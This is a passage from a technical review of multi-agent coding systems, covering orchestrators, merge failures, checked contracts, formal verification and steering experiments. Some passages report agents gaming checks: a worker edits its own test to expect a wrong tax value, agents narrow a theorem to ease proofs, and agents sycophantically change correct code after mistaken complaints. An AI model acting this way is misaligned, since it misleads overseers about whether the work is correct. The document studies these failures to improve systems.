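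The readiness rule prevents a worker from starting too early, but it doesn't identify the most important unit. In two CAID runs on the library minitorch, the team passed 34.3% of the tests in the run where the orchestrator assigned a worker to `autodiff.py`, which much of the library depends on, and 8.7% in the run where it never assigned that file to anyone. The single agent started the file but didn't finish it, and passed 17.4%.

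Adding more workers didn't reliably help either. On Commit0, four workers did better than two, but eight did worse than four. In an early experiment on eight libraries, having the orchestrator review each round of work before merging raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 60.2%, but it also increased the run time from 37 minutes to 61.

### What merging misses

A clean merge shows only that Git could combine the lines. In one *CooperBench* (2026) run, Git reported no conflicts, but one agent's functions were missing from the merged code.

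Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested merging without an orchestrator. They gave two agents related requests for the same project, and in the basic condition neither agent knew about the other. Some pairs of requests needed a common interface, as when one agent writes a lookup function and the other writes the code that calls it. With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined code worked in 57% of these cases, compared with 86% when one agent received both requests. In 53% of the failed parallel runs on such tasks, the code merged successfully but the two halves used different names, signatures or data shapes.

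A model that repairs merge conflicts can't do much about this, because Git reports no conflict for it to repair. On these tasks, the pairs succeeded 54% of the time with either an ordinary Git merge or the repair model. Other requests called for incompatible edits to the same code, and there the repair model raised the average success rate of six combinations of harness and open-weight model from 9% to 19%. Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished code was much more effective. It had a success rate of 60% and used about the same number of tokens.

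That result supports CAID's readiness rule, which also lets a worker read the finished modules it depends on. But under this rule, workers can't write dependent modules at the same time. A team that wants to write them in parallel needs another way to keep the signatures consistent.

### Checked contracts

Stubs give each worker the right signatures at the start, but these may change. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) tested the effect of such changes on 12 functions from Django, a Python web framework. A script renamed each function, gave it an extra required input or changed the type of its result, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the original version. In 105 of 108 runs, the edits merged without a textual conflict, but the combined code failed tests that each change passed separately.

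Xia and colleagues designed the tasks so that the agent had to use the altered function, which makes the 97% failure rate a poor guide to ordinary projects. They found only one such failure in 834 runs based on pairs of real Django changes. However, developers had already reviewed and accepted those changes, and may have made them compatible in the process, so the rate for unreviewed parallel work is still unknown.

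In the constructed tasks, 82% of runs succeeded when the agent received a short message with the new name, input or return type. The researchers generated these messages from changes that were already complete. A working team would need a way to detect each change and tell the workers it affects.

AECP, the system in which Xue and colleagues generate stubs from contracts, gives this job to the harness. AECP's workers share information through two kinds of structured record, one for findings about the code and one for contracts. They can't send each other free-form messages.

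A finding might be that a library works only in a certain version. The worker that discovers this writes it down, names the files it applies to and can attach a few lines of code that test it. The harness runs the test and discards the finding if the test disproves it. When another worker later opens one of those files, the harness adds the finding to that worker's context. It adds at most five findings at a time, each cut to 280 characters, so that they don't fill the context. In the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, workers received about 42 findings per task. A language model that read the records of the runs judged that workers used 36% of them. Findings that had passed a test made up 71% of those delivered and 88% of those used.

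A worker that uses a function or class from another module's contract registers as a user of it. When the worker that owns the module submits its code, a checker compares the code with the contract without running it. If the contract gives a shared class an attribute called `errors` but the code creates `_problems` instead, the checker rejects the submission, and the owner has to change the code or the contract. The checker rejects code only if it can prove a mismatch. Where it can't decide, for example because a result comes from another function, it relies on the worker's own tests. In the same set of runs, it rejected 16% of the submissions.

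If the owner revises the contract, the harness finds every worker that registered for the changed function and marks its knowledge as out of date. That worker can't finish its task until it has read the new version and registered again. For example, if `calculate_tax` gains a second input, the worker on the renderer has to read about the new input before finishing.

Chacón Sartori gave his merging agent a conflict report from a checker that compared two agents' code with each other, so the report couldn't show whose code was right. Comparing each module with a contract does show this, if the contract itself is correct.

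### What AECP gained and cost

Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on NL2Repo, Doc2Repo and CodeProjectEval, three benchmarks that involve writing whole repositories. They compared it with a single agent and two other teams. In one team, the workers exchanged free-form messages. The other was modelled on CAID, with isolated workers and an orchestrator that merged their code. All the teams had three workers and followed the same plan, and the single agent carried out the same planning step.

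Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the single agent passed 47.1% of the hidden tests and AECP passed 52.1%. The 28.2% improvement reported in the abstract is relative to the team with free-form messages, which on average did worse than the single agent. AECP used 46% more output tokens than the single agent. A larger allowance for the single agent would probably not have closed the gap, since it stopped on its own in 97% of its runs.

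AECP brought little benefit with Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest single agent on Doc2Repo and NL2Repo. On Doc2Repo, the single agent scored 0.71 and AECP scored 0.70. The results on NL2Repo were as follows.

| Arrangement, with Claude Opus 4.8 | Share of tests passed | Seconds | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.65 | 868 | 7.5 million |
| Team with free-form messages | 0.51 | 1,194 | 6.9 million |
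| Team modelled on CAID | 0.66 | 1,753 | 10.5 million |
| AECP | 0.68 | 775 | 10.1 million |

The three-point difference between AECP and the single agent is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. AECP has a clearer advantage here over the other teams. It took less than half as long as the team modelled on CAID and scored far higher than the team that used free-form messages. When all the agents were allowed to reason for longer if they chose, the single agent's score rose to 0.67 and AECP's to 0.69, and AECP's token use rose to 14.3 million.

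Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, gained more. Its Doc2Repo score rose from 0.55 as a single agent to 0.66 with AECP. Results also varied with task difficulty. In one run of Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, the single agent did best on the easy tasks and slightly better than AECP on the medium ones, while AECP did best on the hard ones.

AECP's workers share one copy of the files, which seems to contradict Geng and Neubig's finding that separate worktrees work better. When sharing files, Geng and Neubig's workers had only an instruction to avoid each other's files, whereas AECP's workers also had findings, contracts and a harness that enforced them. Xue and colleagues changed the CAID-like team into AECP in two steps, using Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo. Sharing the files and the findings reduced token use from 12.3 million to 9.2 million, and adding the contracts reduced it to 8.0 million. Most of the first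 saving came from less searching and reading of code. Since the first step changed two things, the experiment doesn't show how much of that saving came from the findings.

The case for AECP rests partly on the estimate, given earlier, that rework at module boundaries used 22.2% of the tokens in a team with free-form messages. Claude Opus 5 labelled a turn as rework only if an agent was revising existing code because decisions in different modules clashed, and it had to cite the earlier turns that caused the clash. A failed test alone was not enough. The researchers checked 50 of the flagged events by hand and agreed with all of them. That makes false alarms unlikely, but it doesn't show how many cases the model missed, so 22.2% may be too low.

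A fixed team of three workers took longer than necessary on many tasks. When Xue and colleagues let the orchestrator choose the number of workers from the dependency graph, it chose one for 39 of the 104 NL2Repo tasks, two for 17, three for 45 and more than three for only 3. The average score stayed at 0.66, and the average time fell from 786 seconds to 639. Nearly all the saving came from the 39 tasks with one worker, which averaged 403 seconds instead of 749 and scored 0.82 either way. Before any worker writes code, the orchestrator can apparently identify many of the tasks that don't need a team.

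The quality of the models still mattered more than the protocol. With the cheap model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every role, AECP scored 0.425 on NL2Repo and cost $0.12 per repository. Making Opus 4.8 the orchestrator raised the score to 0.502 and the cost to $0.69. Using Opus 4.8 for the workers too raised the score to 0.680 and the cost to $2.03. Removing free-form messages also stopped a compromised worker from sending the others malicious instructions in messages, though the worker could still have put them in shared code.

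### Euros and cents

AECP's checker compares the form of an API, not what the code does. Suppose the contract for the invoicing program states that `calculate_tax` takes an invoice and returns a whole number of cents. The invoice stores its total in cents, and a worker writes this:

```python
def calculate_tax(invoice: Invoice) -> int:
    return round(invoice.total / 100 * invoice.rate)
```

For a €100 invoice taxed at 20%, the total is 10,000 cents and the tax should be 2,000 cents. The function converts the total to euros and returns the tax as 20. Its name, input and declared result match the contract, so it passes a signature check. The renderer then treats the 20 as cents and prints a tax of €0.20.

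A separate data type for cents would let a type checker reject a function that declares its result in euros. However, a worker could still take a value of 20 euros and label it as 20 cents. The worker's own tests may contain the same mistake, as they did in the bank-statement program, so it is safer to have another agent write the tests from the contract.

Behaviour can also depend on two modules at once. Xia and colleagues describe a shop that keeps its prices in a database. One worker speeds up the program by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and changes the existing update function to delete the copy whenever it changes a price. Another worker, unaware of this, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. The edits merge cleanly and all the signatures match, but after the second worker's function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program still shows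 100. The workers needed a shared rule that every update must delete the stored copy, which a contract that lists only functions and types cannot express.

Programmers can write such rules in a form that a computer can check. The usual notation is

{P} f {Q}

The precondition P is what must be true when a program calls the function f, and the postcondition Q is what must be true when f finishes. For the tax function, P might require a total of at least zero and a rate between 0 and 1, while Q could be

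|result − total × rate| ≤ 1/2

where both the total and the result are in cents. The condition means that the result must be within half a cent of the exact tax. In the example it requires 2,000, so the answer 20 violates it. A test checks the condition for particular invoices, while a proof covers every invoice that satisfies P.

### VERDICT

Proofs also allow modules to be checked separately. To prove that the renderer is correct, a checker needs the tax function's conditions but not its code. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this to divide the verification of existing C programs among many agents. Each function has its own agent, which writes that function's conditions and is the only one allowed to change them. Frama-C, an established program for analysing C code, checks whether the code satisfies the conditions.

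Earlier tools started with the functions that call no others and worked upwards, so the functions at the top had to wait. In VERDICT, all the agents can start together. If an agent needs conditions for a called function and finds none yet, it reads that function's code and assumes some. These assumed conditions serve as a stub would, but they are an assumption about the function's behaviour rather than an empty function.

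The assumptions may turn out to be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a function `reverse` reverses a list by repeatedly calling `swap` to exchange two elements. If the agent for `swap` guarantees too little, the agent for `reverse` can't prove that the list ends up in reverse order, so it demands a stronger postcondition. It can also ask for a weaker precondition, for example if `swap` accepts the two positions only in a certain order. Sometimes the fault lies in `reverse` itself, because it doesn't require its caller to supply a valid list. Its agent then adds this requirement, and the system notifies the agents of all the functions that call `reverse`, which must recheck their proofs. Changes can therefore spread to both calling and called functions until the conditions agree.

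The largest test was a program of 20,423 lines that reads X.509 certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. The aim was to rule out runtime errors, such as reading from invalid memory or dividing by zero. Using Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 16 agents at once, VERDICT took 339 minutes on average, and Frama-C confirmed all the checks for runtime errors. About 9% of the other conditions, which the agents had written, remained unproved, and Lin, Wang and colleagues call the result near-complete. PREGUSS, an earlier automatic tool using the same model, took 4,209 minutes and settled 58% of the checks for runtime errors, but VERDICT cost 2.7 times as much. Experts had originally spent months verifying this program by hand.

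Reconciling the assumptions greatly reduced the speedup from parallel work. On one part of the certificate program, with chains of calls ten levels deep, verification took 150 minutes with one agent at a time and 21 minutes with up to 32. The initial round alone would have been 19 times as fast, which suggests that reconciliation took more than half of the 21 minutes. But reconciliation was necessary. When the researchers removed the agents' ability to send demands, the share of conditions proved on the two programs with the deepest chains fell from 99.7% to 81%.

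VERDICT would probably not catch the error in the tax function. Returning 20 instead of 2,000 causes no runtime error, and an agent that derives the conditions from the code could record that the function divides by 100. Frama-C would then confirm that the function meets this condition. Another agent would object only if its own proof depended on the amount being in cents, and code that only prints the number needs no such proof. To catch the error, someone has to state the correct behaviour independently of the code.

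### WybeCoder and the cost of a specification

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) starts from such independent statements. Its agents receive a specification, made up of a precondition and a postcondition, and have to write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Programs with loops need additional statements called invariants, which remain true after each pass through the loop. For a loop that adds up invoice items, the invariant would be that after i passes, the running total equals the sum of the first i items. WybeCoder's agents write the invariants as well. An automatic solver proves the routine steps, and in the team version, separate workers try to prove the rest. If a worker concludes that its step can't be proved, it requests a change to the program or its invariants.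 The system keeps the proofs that still apply after the change.

Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the best results, 74% on Verina and 62% on Clever, two benchmarks of small programming tasks with formal specifications. It made up to 16 independent attempts at each task, with no division of labour. A team using the same model reached 67% and 58%. Of the four models that Gloeckle and colleagues tested in both arrangements, only Gemini 3 Pro did better as a team. The researchers saw more promise for teams on harder problems. One team used 357 workers in total to prove that a version of heapsort, a standard method of sorting a list, was correct. The researchers had divided the algorithm into three parts and written a specification for each by hand. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well need fewer workers.

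Writing a good specification is difficult. In 12 of the Verina tasks, agents proved that no program could meet the specification, because some permitted input had no acceptable output. (The score of 74% counts these proofs as successes.) Agents can detect this kind of mistake, but if a specification can be met and describes the wrong behaviour, they will produce a wrong program with a valid proof.

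A specification can also omit something that the user cares about. Gloeckle and colleagues wanted programs that worked through their data step by step, as most practical software does. But many specifications contained a formula for the answer and didn't restrict the method, so agents often copied the formula into the program, which made the proof trivial. When the researchers had another language model reject such programs, the success rate of a GPT-5 team on Verina fell from 75% to 52%.

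Even the one-line condition for the tax function is incomplete. On a sale of €2.50 at 19%, the exact tax is 47.5 cents, and the condition accepts both 47 and 48. The condition also applies only to the invoice total. For three such items, a program that rounds each item's tax up charges 144 cents in tax, while one that adds the exact amounts first and then rounds up charges 143. Tax rules may allow only one of these methods, so whoever writes the specification has to check them before any agent can prove the program correct.

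## Guidance and feedback from the orchestrator

Even with a correct specification, a worker needs to know which part to build, where to look and when to stop. The orchestrator can give guidance before the work begins, steer the worker during the work, and give feedback on the result. It can see and change different things at each stage.

| | What the orchestrator sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
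| Guidance before the work | The request, the contract, existing code and reports on earlier work | The worker's task, instructions, files, tools and model |
| Steering during the work | Progress reports, test results so far and the remaining budget | The worker's next step, or whether the work continues |
| Feedback after the work | The finished code, its test results and the worker's summary | Whether to merge the code, return it with corrections or give the task to another worker |

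*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes how an orchestrator guides workers in a team that translated a theorem from theoretical physics, with its proof, into Lean. When the orchestrator starts a worker, it chooses the worker's role, instructions, background notes and model, as well as the files the worker will read and edit. The notes may list statements that earlier workers found to be false, so that the new worker doesn't try to prove them again. The worker has to find anything else it needs by itself.

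*LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for steering in which the orchestrator, called the controller, directs a single worker and can't open or edit files. Each time the worker finishes a segment of work, a temporary agent with a copy of the worker's conversation reports on the task, the progress, the checks run and the open problems. The controller reads this report, the parts of the conversation it cites and the number of steps left. It then tells the worker to continue or to check something, or ends the run. An instruction to continue includes a goal, the required results, any forbidden actions and a condition for handing back control.

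*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains a small model to give strategic advice at intermediate steps, while a larger coding agent does all the searching and editing. The argument for stepping in early is that many failures on long tasks come from flawed reasoning rather than a single wrong command. Feedback at the end can identify the flaw, but by then the worker has used its budget on the wrong approach. An orchestrator that finishes before its workers do can't give them feedback.

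### Test results and opinions

A failed test shows what the code did on a particular input, while a reviewing model's comment is a prediction about the code and may be wrong even if it sounds equally certain.

In *SAFEdit*, Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that produces feedback from the long log of a failed test run by extracting the name of the test, the type of error, and the expected and actual values. In their example, a test of subtraction expected 2 and got 8, which is what happens if the code adds 5 and 3 instead of subtracting. The message also advises the worker to change the logic to match the expected result. The code did return 8 whether or not the test is right, but the advice is good only if the test is right.

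Developers' reactions give some idea of how often AI reviewers are wrong. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 17,500 comments by the reviewing tool CodeRabbit that developers had rejected. The suggestion was invalid in 58% of them and conflicted with a deliberate design choice or the developer's preferences in the other 42%. These figures exclude accepted comments, so they aren't CodeRabbit's overall error rate. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), which includes accepted comments, developers accepted the agent's comment in 114 discussions, called it incorrect in 67 and defended the code as intentional in 112.

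Those developers knew why the code was written that way and could refuse to change it. An orchestrator that has read only a worker's summary can easily mistake a deliberate decision for an error and object to it, and the worker may comply.

### Google Labs' MoMoA

Google Labs' *An Orchestrated Dynamic Mixture of Mixture of Agents* describes MoMoA, an experimental coding system built around disagreement between agents. Suppose a user asks it to add refunds to the invoicing program. The orchestrator divides the request into tasks and opens a "work phase" for one of them, such as changing the tax module. A model then picks two "experts", each with its own instructions, and a "room", which is a set of instructions and tools for one type of work. The experts take turns discussing the problem and using the tools. Once they agree the task is complete, they report to the orchestrator, which reviews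 the report and opens the next phase.

Both experts are instructed to question each other's assumptions and recheck each other's calculations. They may also have opposite preferences, as in Google Labs' example of a conservative senior developer who favours proven solutions and a creative developer who looks for unusual ones. The creative expert's model can run at a setting that makes its output more varied.

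When the orchestrator thinks the project is finished, it opens a validation phase. Experts compare the program with the original requirements, looking for missing work and unrequested additions. If they find problems, the orchestrator opens more work phases and continues until validation passes or it concludes that the project is impossible. About every 15 minutes, another agent called the Overseer reads a lightly summarised log of all the conversations, mainly to check whether the team is stuck. It can give hints, restart the project or abandon it.

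The orchestrator sees each phase's final report and file changes, but not the experts' discussion. The experts can't see the orchestrator's conversation or the discussions in other phases. One reason for this separation is context rot, where an agent in a long conversation may apply an instruction to the wrong task or mistake solving a side problem for finishing the job. Separate contexts also help with checking, because reading the author's confident explanation could sway a reviewer.

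An error therefore has to get past the other expert, the orchestrator, later work phases, the validation phase and the Overseer. If each of the five independently missed 40% of errors, only about 1% (0.4⁵) would reach the user. But agents that run on the same model may share misconceptions. If these make all five miss the same 10% of errors, about 11% get through. Keeping their contexts separate stops agents from picking up mistakes from each other's conversations, but they can still make the same mistake independently.

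Google Labs says that MoMoA on the smaller Gemini Flash models often produces better work than a simple single agent on the larger Gemini Pro models. Google Labs gives no benchmark results, so the size of this advantage is unknown. MoMoA is slow, making at least seven model calls even when the first answer is correct. Google Labs says its most common failure is doing correct work that covers either less than the user wanted or more.

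### When the orchestrator is wrong

Suppose the worker on the tax module has written a correct function that returns 2,000 cents for a €100 invoice taxed at 20%. The worker's summary gives the result as "tax: 2000". The orchestrator reads this as euros, decides that the tax is a hundred times too high and tells the worker to divide by 100. The worker does so and changes its test to expect 20. All its tests pass, but the invoice now shows a tax of €0.20 instead of €20.

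Workers can give in to mistaken criticism. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how coding agents respond to mistaken complaints from a user. Depending on the model, they made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of the complaints, sometimes without saying they agreed. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that agents facing repeated requests removed code they had added a few turns earlier and restored code they had deleted. GPT-5.4 removed the most of its own additions, 13 per codebase.

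The criticism in the complaint experiments came from a user, but a worker may not distinguish much between a user and an orchestrator. In LoopArena, for instance, the harness delivers the controller's instructions as user messages. Google Labs likewise observes that models tend to agree when a user says they are wrong, even when they are right.

Telling workers to stand firm is a poor remedy. In the same complaint experiments, such rules made one model leave its code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports about unfinished work. A better method was to have the agent record, before replying, which claims about its code it had tested. It could then defend the tested parts, ask for a concrete failing case, and still accept criticism of the rest. Unnecessary edits fell, but still followed 23% to 50% of mistaken complaints, and the agent attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports. With 3.8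 Flash, task completion rose from 55% to 70%.

In the tax example, a signature check again misses the error. A test that another agent wrote from the contract would catch it, if the worker can't edit that test the way it edited its own.

The orchestrator could also be required to support each criticism with an input, the expected output and the line of the contract that requires it. Here it would have to claim that 10,000 cents at a rate of 0.2 gives a tax of 20, even though the contract says that amounts are in cents. Wang and colleagues leave some of this checking to the worker, which is prompted to treat the controller's explanation of a problem as a hypothesis to check, rely on the files if the two conflict, and report the discrepancy.

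As a further safeguard, MoMoA has a tool for sending questions to a larger model. This model receives the user's request, the files and the changes, but not the conversation that led to the question. Its instructions include a warning that the agent asking is often confident and wrong. The larger model would probably catch the tax error if the files included the contract, but it might miss an error that both models tend to make.

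Running the code again after every correction limits the damage from bad advice. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a team that writes programs for designing physical structures. In one case, a reviewer's suggestion introduced a new error instead of fixing the old one, but the team recovered by continuing to run and review the code. This works for errors that stop the program, but the tax function runs normally and returns the wrong answer, so the team also needs a test that checks for the right one. If the contract wrongly says euros, all of these safeguards will enforce the mistake unless an agent or a person goes back to the original request.

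### Plans and test feedback

A worker can also misread correct guidance. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, studied MetaGPT and two other teams in which a planner writes out the steps and a coder turns them into a program. They took programming questions that the teams could solve and had GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning. A search program repeated this for each question until the team failed it ten times out of ten or the search reached its limit. The share of questions solved fell by between 7.9% and 83.3%, depending on the team, the model and the set of questions. Ordinary rewording would do less harm, because the program was searching for wordings that made the teams fail.

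The researchers examined 150 of these failures. They judged the plan wrong in 23 cases and the question ambiguous or otherwise invalid in 14. In the other 113 (75%), they considered the plan sound but found that the coder had not carried it out correctly. One question asked for a function that removes every number occurring more than once, so that 1, 2, 2, 3 becomes 1, 3. The plan said only to "remove all duplicates", and the coder kept one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3. Misunderstood concepts like this accounted for 33% of the 113 cases, missing conditions for 22%, edge cases for 20%, complicated logic for 16%, and phrases about quantities or positions for 10%.

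That plan was arguably unsound, since it left out the one definition the coder needed. The problem is much like a missing line in a contract, and the remedy was likewise to supply the missing information. Lyu, Chen and colleagues added a monitor agent that explained the plan's concepts, conditions and edge cases to the coder and then compared the code with the explanation. With this agent and several wordings of each question, the system solved between 40.0% and 88.9% of the questions that had failed. The researchers took the success rate without the repair to be zero because every earlier attempt had failed, so a few of these successes may be luck. They also didn't test a single agent on the reworded questions, and it might have failed on them too. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and current workers probably misread fewer plans.

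SAFEdit, by Tarshish and colleagues, combines a plan with feedback from tests. A planner lists the required changes without writing any code, an editor applies them literally, and a verifier runs the tests. If a test fails, the editor receives the short report described earlier and tries again, for up to three rounds. The researchers tested SAFEdit on 445 small editing tasks with instructions in five languages, running every agent on GPT-4.1. It completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with 60.0% for a single agent with the same model, tests and limit on rounds.

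Only 51.2% of SAFEdit's edits passed on the first try, so the test feedback added 17.4 points. The plan's value is less clear because the single agent also had test feedback, and Tarshish and colleagues didn't run SAFEdit without its planner. The 8.6-point advantage could come from the plan, the clearer reports or the division of roles. As in Commit0, the same tests guided the editor and determined the score, so the 17.4 points measure how well the editor repairs code when it can see exactly what it will be marked on. A team whose own tests cover less than the hidden tests would gain less from feedback.

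### Changing the orchestrator and keeping the worker

LoopArena isolates the effect of steering by changing the controller while the worker always runs on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus model. Wang and colleagues gave the worker 80 long programming tasks, three times each, under six different controllers. They also ran it with no controller, and with a script that only repeated the original goal whenever the worker stopped, until the worker declared the goal complete.

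| Controller | Runs that succeeded | Worker's steps per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.50% | 136 | $2.61 |
| Script repeating the goal | 31.25% | 211 | $9.47 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.17% | 189 | $11.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.33% | 331 | $32.66 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.75% | 224 | $11.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.75% | 324 | $20.63 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 34.17% | 243 | $12.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.25% | 356 | $34.68 |

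The script gave the worker no new information, yet it raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Much of the benefit of steering may therefore come from making the worker continue when it would otherwise have stopped. The best controller, GPT-5.5, added another 5 points, at more than three times the script's cost. Two of the six controllers did worse than the script. One of them, GLM 5.2, did worse than no controller, partly because about 15% of its responses reached the length limit, usually before it gave any instruction.

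The benefit of a controller also varied widely by type of task. On SlopCodeBench tasks, where the specification arrives in stages, the worker succeeded in 16 of 63 runs with GPT-5.5 as controller, compared with 5 without a controller and 3 with the script. On LoopsBench tasks, it succeeded in 40 of 90 runs without a controller, 53 with the script and 52 with GPT-5.5. On BeyondSWE tasks, no controller added more than one success to the 21 the worker achieved alone. A good controller seems to help most when the worker has to keep meeting earlier requirements while adding new ones.

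Wang and colleagues also tested the controllers on single decisions. They stopped runs at 160 points, wrote four possible instructions for each, and carried out all four to see which led to the best result. They kept only the cases in which the same instruction gave the best result twice. The controllers then had to pick the best instruction using only the progress report. They were right between 43% and 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so even the best controller often chose an inferior instruction.

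The ManagerWorker system gives the orchestrator more influence over the code. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) pairs a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a weaker and cheaper one, GPT-5-mini. The manager reads a bug report and sends the worker up to three questions about the code, such as how a function handles missing values. After at most three rounds of questions, the manager writes a plan, ideally with the exact lines to replace. The worker makes the changes, and the manager reviews them and may ask for revisions. Liu tested the system on 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark based on real Python projects.

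| Arrangement | Bugs fixed | Strong model's tokens per bug (estimate) | Weak model's tokens per bug (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, weak worker | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Strong model alone | 60% | 30,000 | none |
| Strong model only reviews the weak worker's code | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak model alone | 51% | none | 15,000 |

Guidance from the manager raised the weak worker's result by 11 points, while reviews alone raised it by 2. Liu concludes that a manager's value comes from directing the work, not reviewing it. The managed worker also had about twice as many tokens as the reviewed one, which might have explained the difference. But when Sonnet 4.6 managed GPT-5-mini, they fixed 32 of 50 bugs, while GPT-5-mini managing itself fixed only 21 of the same 50 with even more tokens. Only the manager's model changed, so this is the study's best evidence that the quality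 of guidance matters.

GPT-5-mini alone fixed 22 of those 50 bugs. The weak pair fixed 21, which Liu describes as worse and blames on plausible but wrong plans that the worker followed faithfully. That may well happen, and it would be another example of the hard case, but a difference of one bug can't establish it. In this test, adding the weak manager brought no measurable benefit and used about five times as many tokens.

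LoopArena seems to contradict Liu's view that the manager must be stronger than the worker. Qwen3.7-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8 were equally good at directing a Qwen3.7-Plus worker. The findings may differ because the orchestrators gave different kinds of guidance. Liu's manager often supplied the repair itself, so the result depended on whether the manager could solve the problem. The LoopArena controllers set goals and asked for checks, while the worker kept its own conversation and worked out the code.

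Liu also tested three ways of wording the plan on 50 bugs. When the worker had to follow every plan exactly, it fixed 52% and produced no usable change for 8 of the bugs. When it could use its own judgement throughout, it fixed 54% but sometimes made unwanted changes. It fixed 64% when it had freedom on the first attempt and exact instructions on later ones. The first attempt shows where the manager has misunderstood the code, so the manager can correct its instructions. In one case, the fix needed a parameter that wasn't in the plan, and the team succeeded only because the worker added it on its own.

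### Delegation patterns in the tensor-network project

Lu and colleagues give an unusually detailed record of how an orchestrator delegated work over several months, in which three patterns of delegation recurred. Their agents translated a theorem about when two sets of matrices describe the same family of quantum states. The project produced a library of about 227,000 lines, roughly a quarter of them for this theorem.

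In parallel dispatch, the orchestrator gave three to five workers separate groups of files, merged their results and then had Lean check the whole project. In scout-then-prove, a worker on a cheap model first searched Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, for useful results and wrote a memo with their exact statements. The orchestrator passed the memo to a worker on an expensive model, which wrote the proof. Finding the right existing result often saved the most effort. In review-repair cycles, one agent listed discrepancies between the Lean code, the written outline of the proof and the published papers, and another corrected them. Two or three rounds were usually enough.

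The researchers say they neither enforced nor hinted at these patterns. However, the orchestrator's published instructions call for two of the three, delegating independent steps at the same time and searching Mathlib before assigning any proof. The researchers developed the agents' roles during the first weeks, so they may have added these instructions after the orchestrator had begun working this way. As published, the project is weak evidence that an orchestrator discovers such patterns without help.

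Lean gave the workers excellent feedback on their proofs, but it doesn't check whether the theorem is the intended one. Early on, the agents added a condition that made the theorem easier to prove but limited it to a much smaller set of cases, and they built many later results on it. Lean accepted the proofs, and the researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed the outline.

The orchestrator accounted for 43% of the $20,206 recorded cost of model use for the whole library, compared with 37% for the workers writing proofs. An orchestrator call cost $40 on average and a call to a proof writer $8, because the orchestrator needed so much of the project in its context.

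## Choosing the workers: roles, models and number

In the tensor-network project, the orchestrator used a cheap model to search the library and an expensive one to write the proofs. These workers also differed in their instructions and information, so we can't tell from this project which difference mattered. Other researchers have varied the model, instructions and information one at a time, along with the number of workers.

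### What makes a worker an expert

An orchestrator can specialise a worker by giving it a role prompt ("you are a security engineer"), by giving it tools or information that the other workers lack, or by running it on a different model. A stronger model may solve problems that the others can't, and extra tools and information let the same model do or know more. A role prompt that contains only a job title gives the worker no new abilities or information, and at most directs its attention.

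Fu and colleagues make the usual argument that roles let each agent concentrate on one part of the work and contribute its own capabilities and perspective. But workers that share a model, tools and information have the same capabilities. The role titles are also fairly arbitrary. In the systems the survey covers, the agent that writes the code may be called a Coder, a Programmer, an Engineer or a Developer.

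Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested job titles separately from other kinds of expertise. They gave GPT-4o-mini data-science tasks and added a job title (data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer), a job title with a plan that the model wrote for itself, an expert-written procedure, or a tool that describes the dataset. The table gives F1 scores for four classification tasks. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

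| What the model received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| A job title | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| A job title and its own plan | 37.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 65.0–66.0 |
| An expert's procedure, no title | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| The dataset tool, no title | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |

The titles made almost no difference, while the expert's procedure helped greatly on three of the four tasks. With the procedure and a title, the model scored a perfect 100 on Yelp, which is suspicious because the procedure may have pointed to a column that reveals the answer. The tool helped on WiFi, where the model apparently lacked information about the data, but it lowered the score on EU-IT. Orogat and colleagues think the description drew the model towards features it couldn't use. These tasks don't involve building software,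 and newer models may respond differently to titles.

A role prompt can also contain more than a title. In *RoleFlow* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trained model assembles a chain of agents for each task and can ask for new specialists, whose prompts another model writes. The researchers tested these prompts on three sets of questions that require several facts to answer. Replacing every specialist's prompt with one sentence about being a helpful assistant lowered the F1 score by 4 to 7 points, while removing the specialists altogether lowered it by 10 to 26 points. At least half of the specialists' benefit therefore remained without specialised prompts, and much of it probably came from having another agent work on the question at all.

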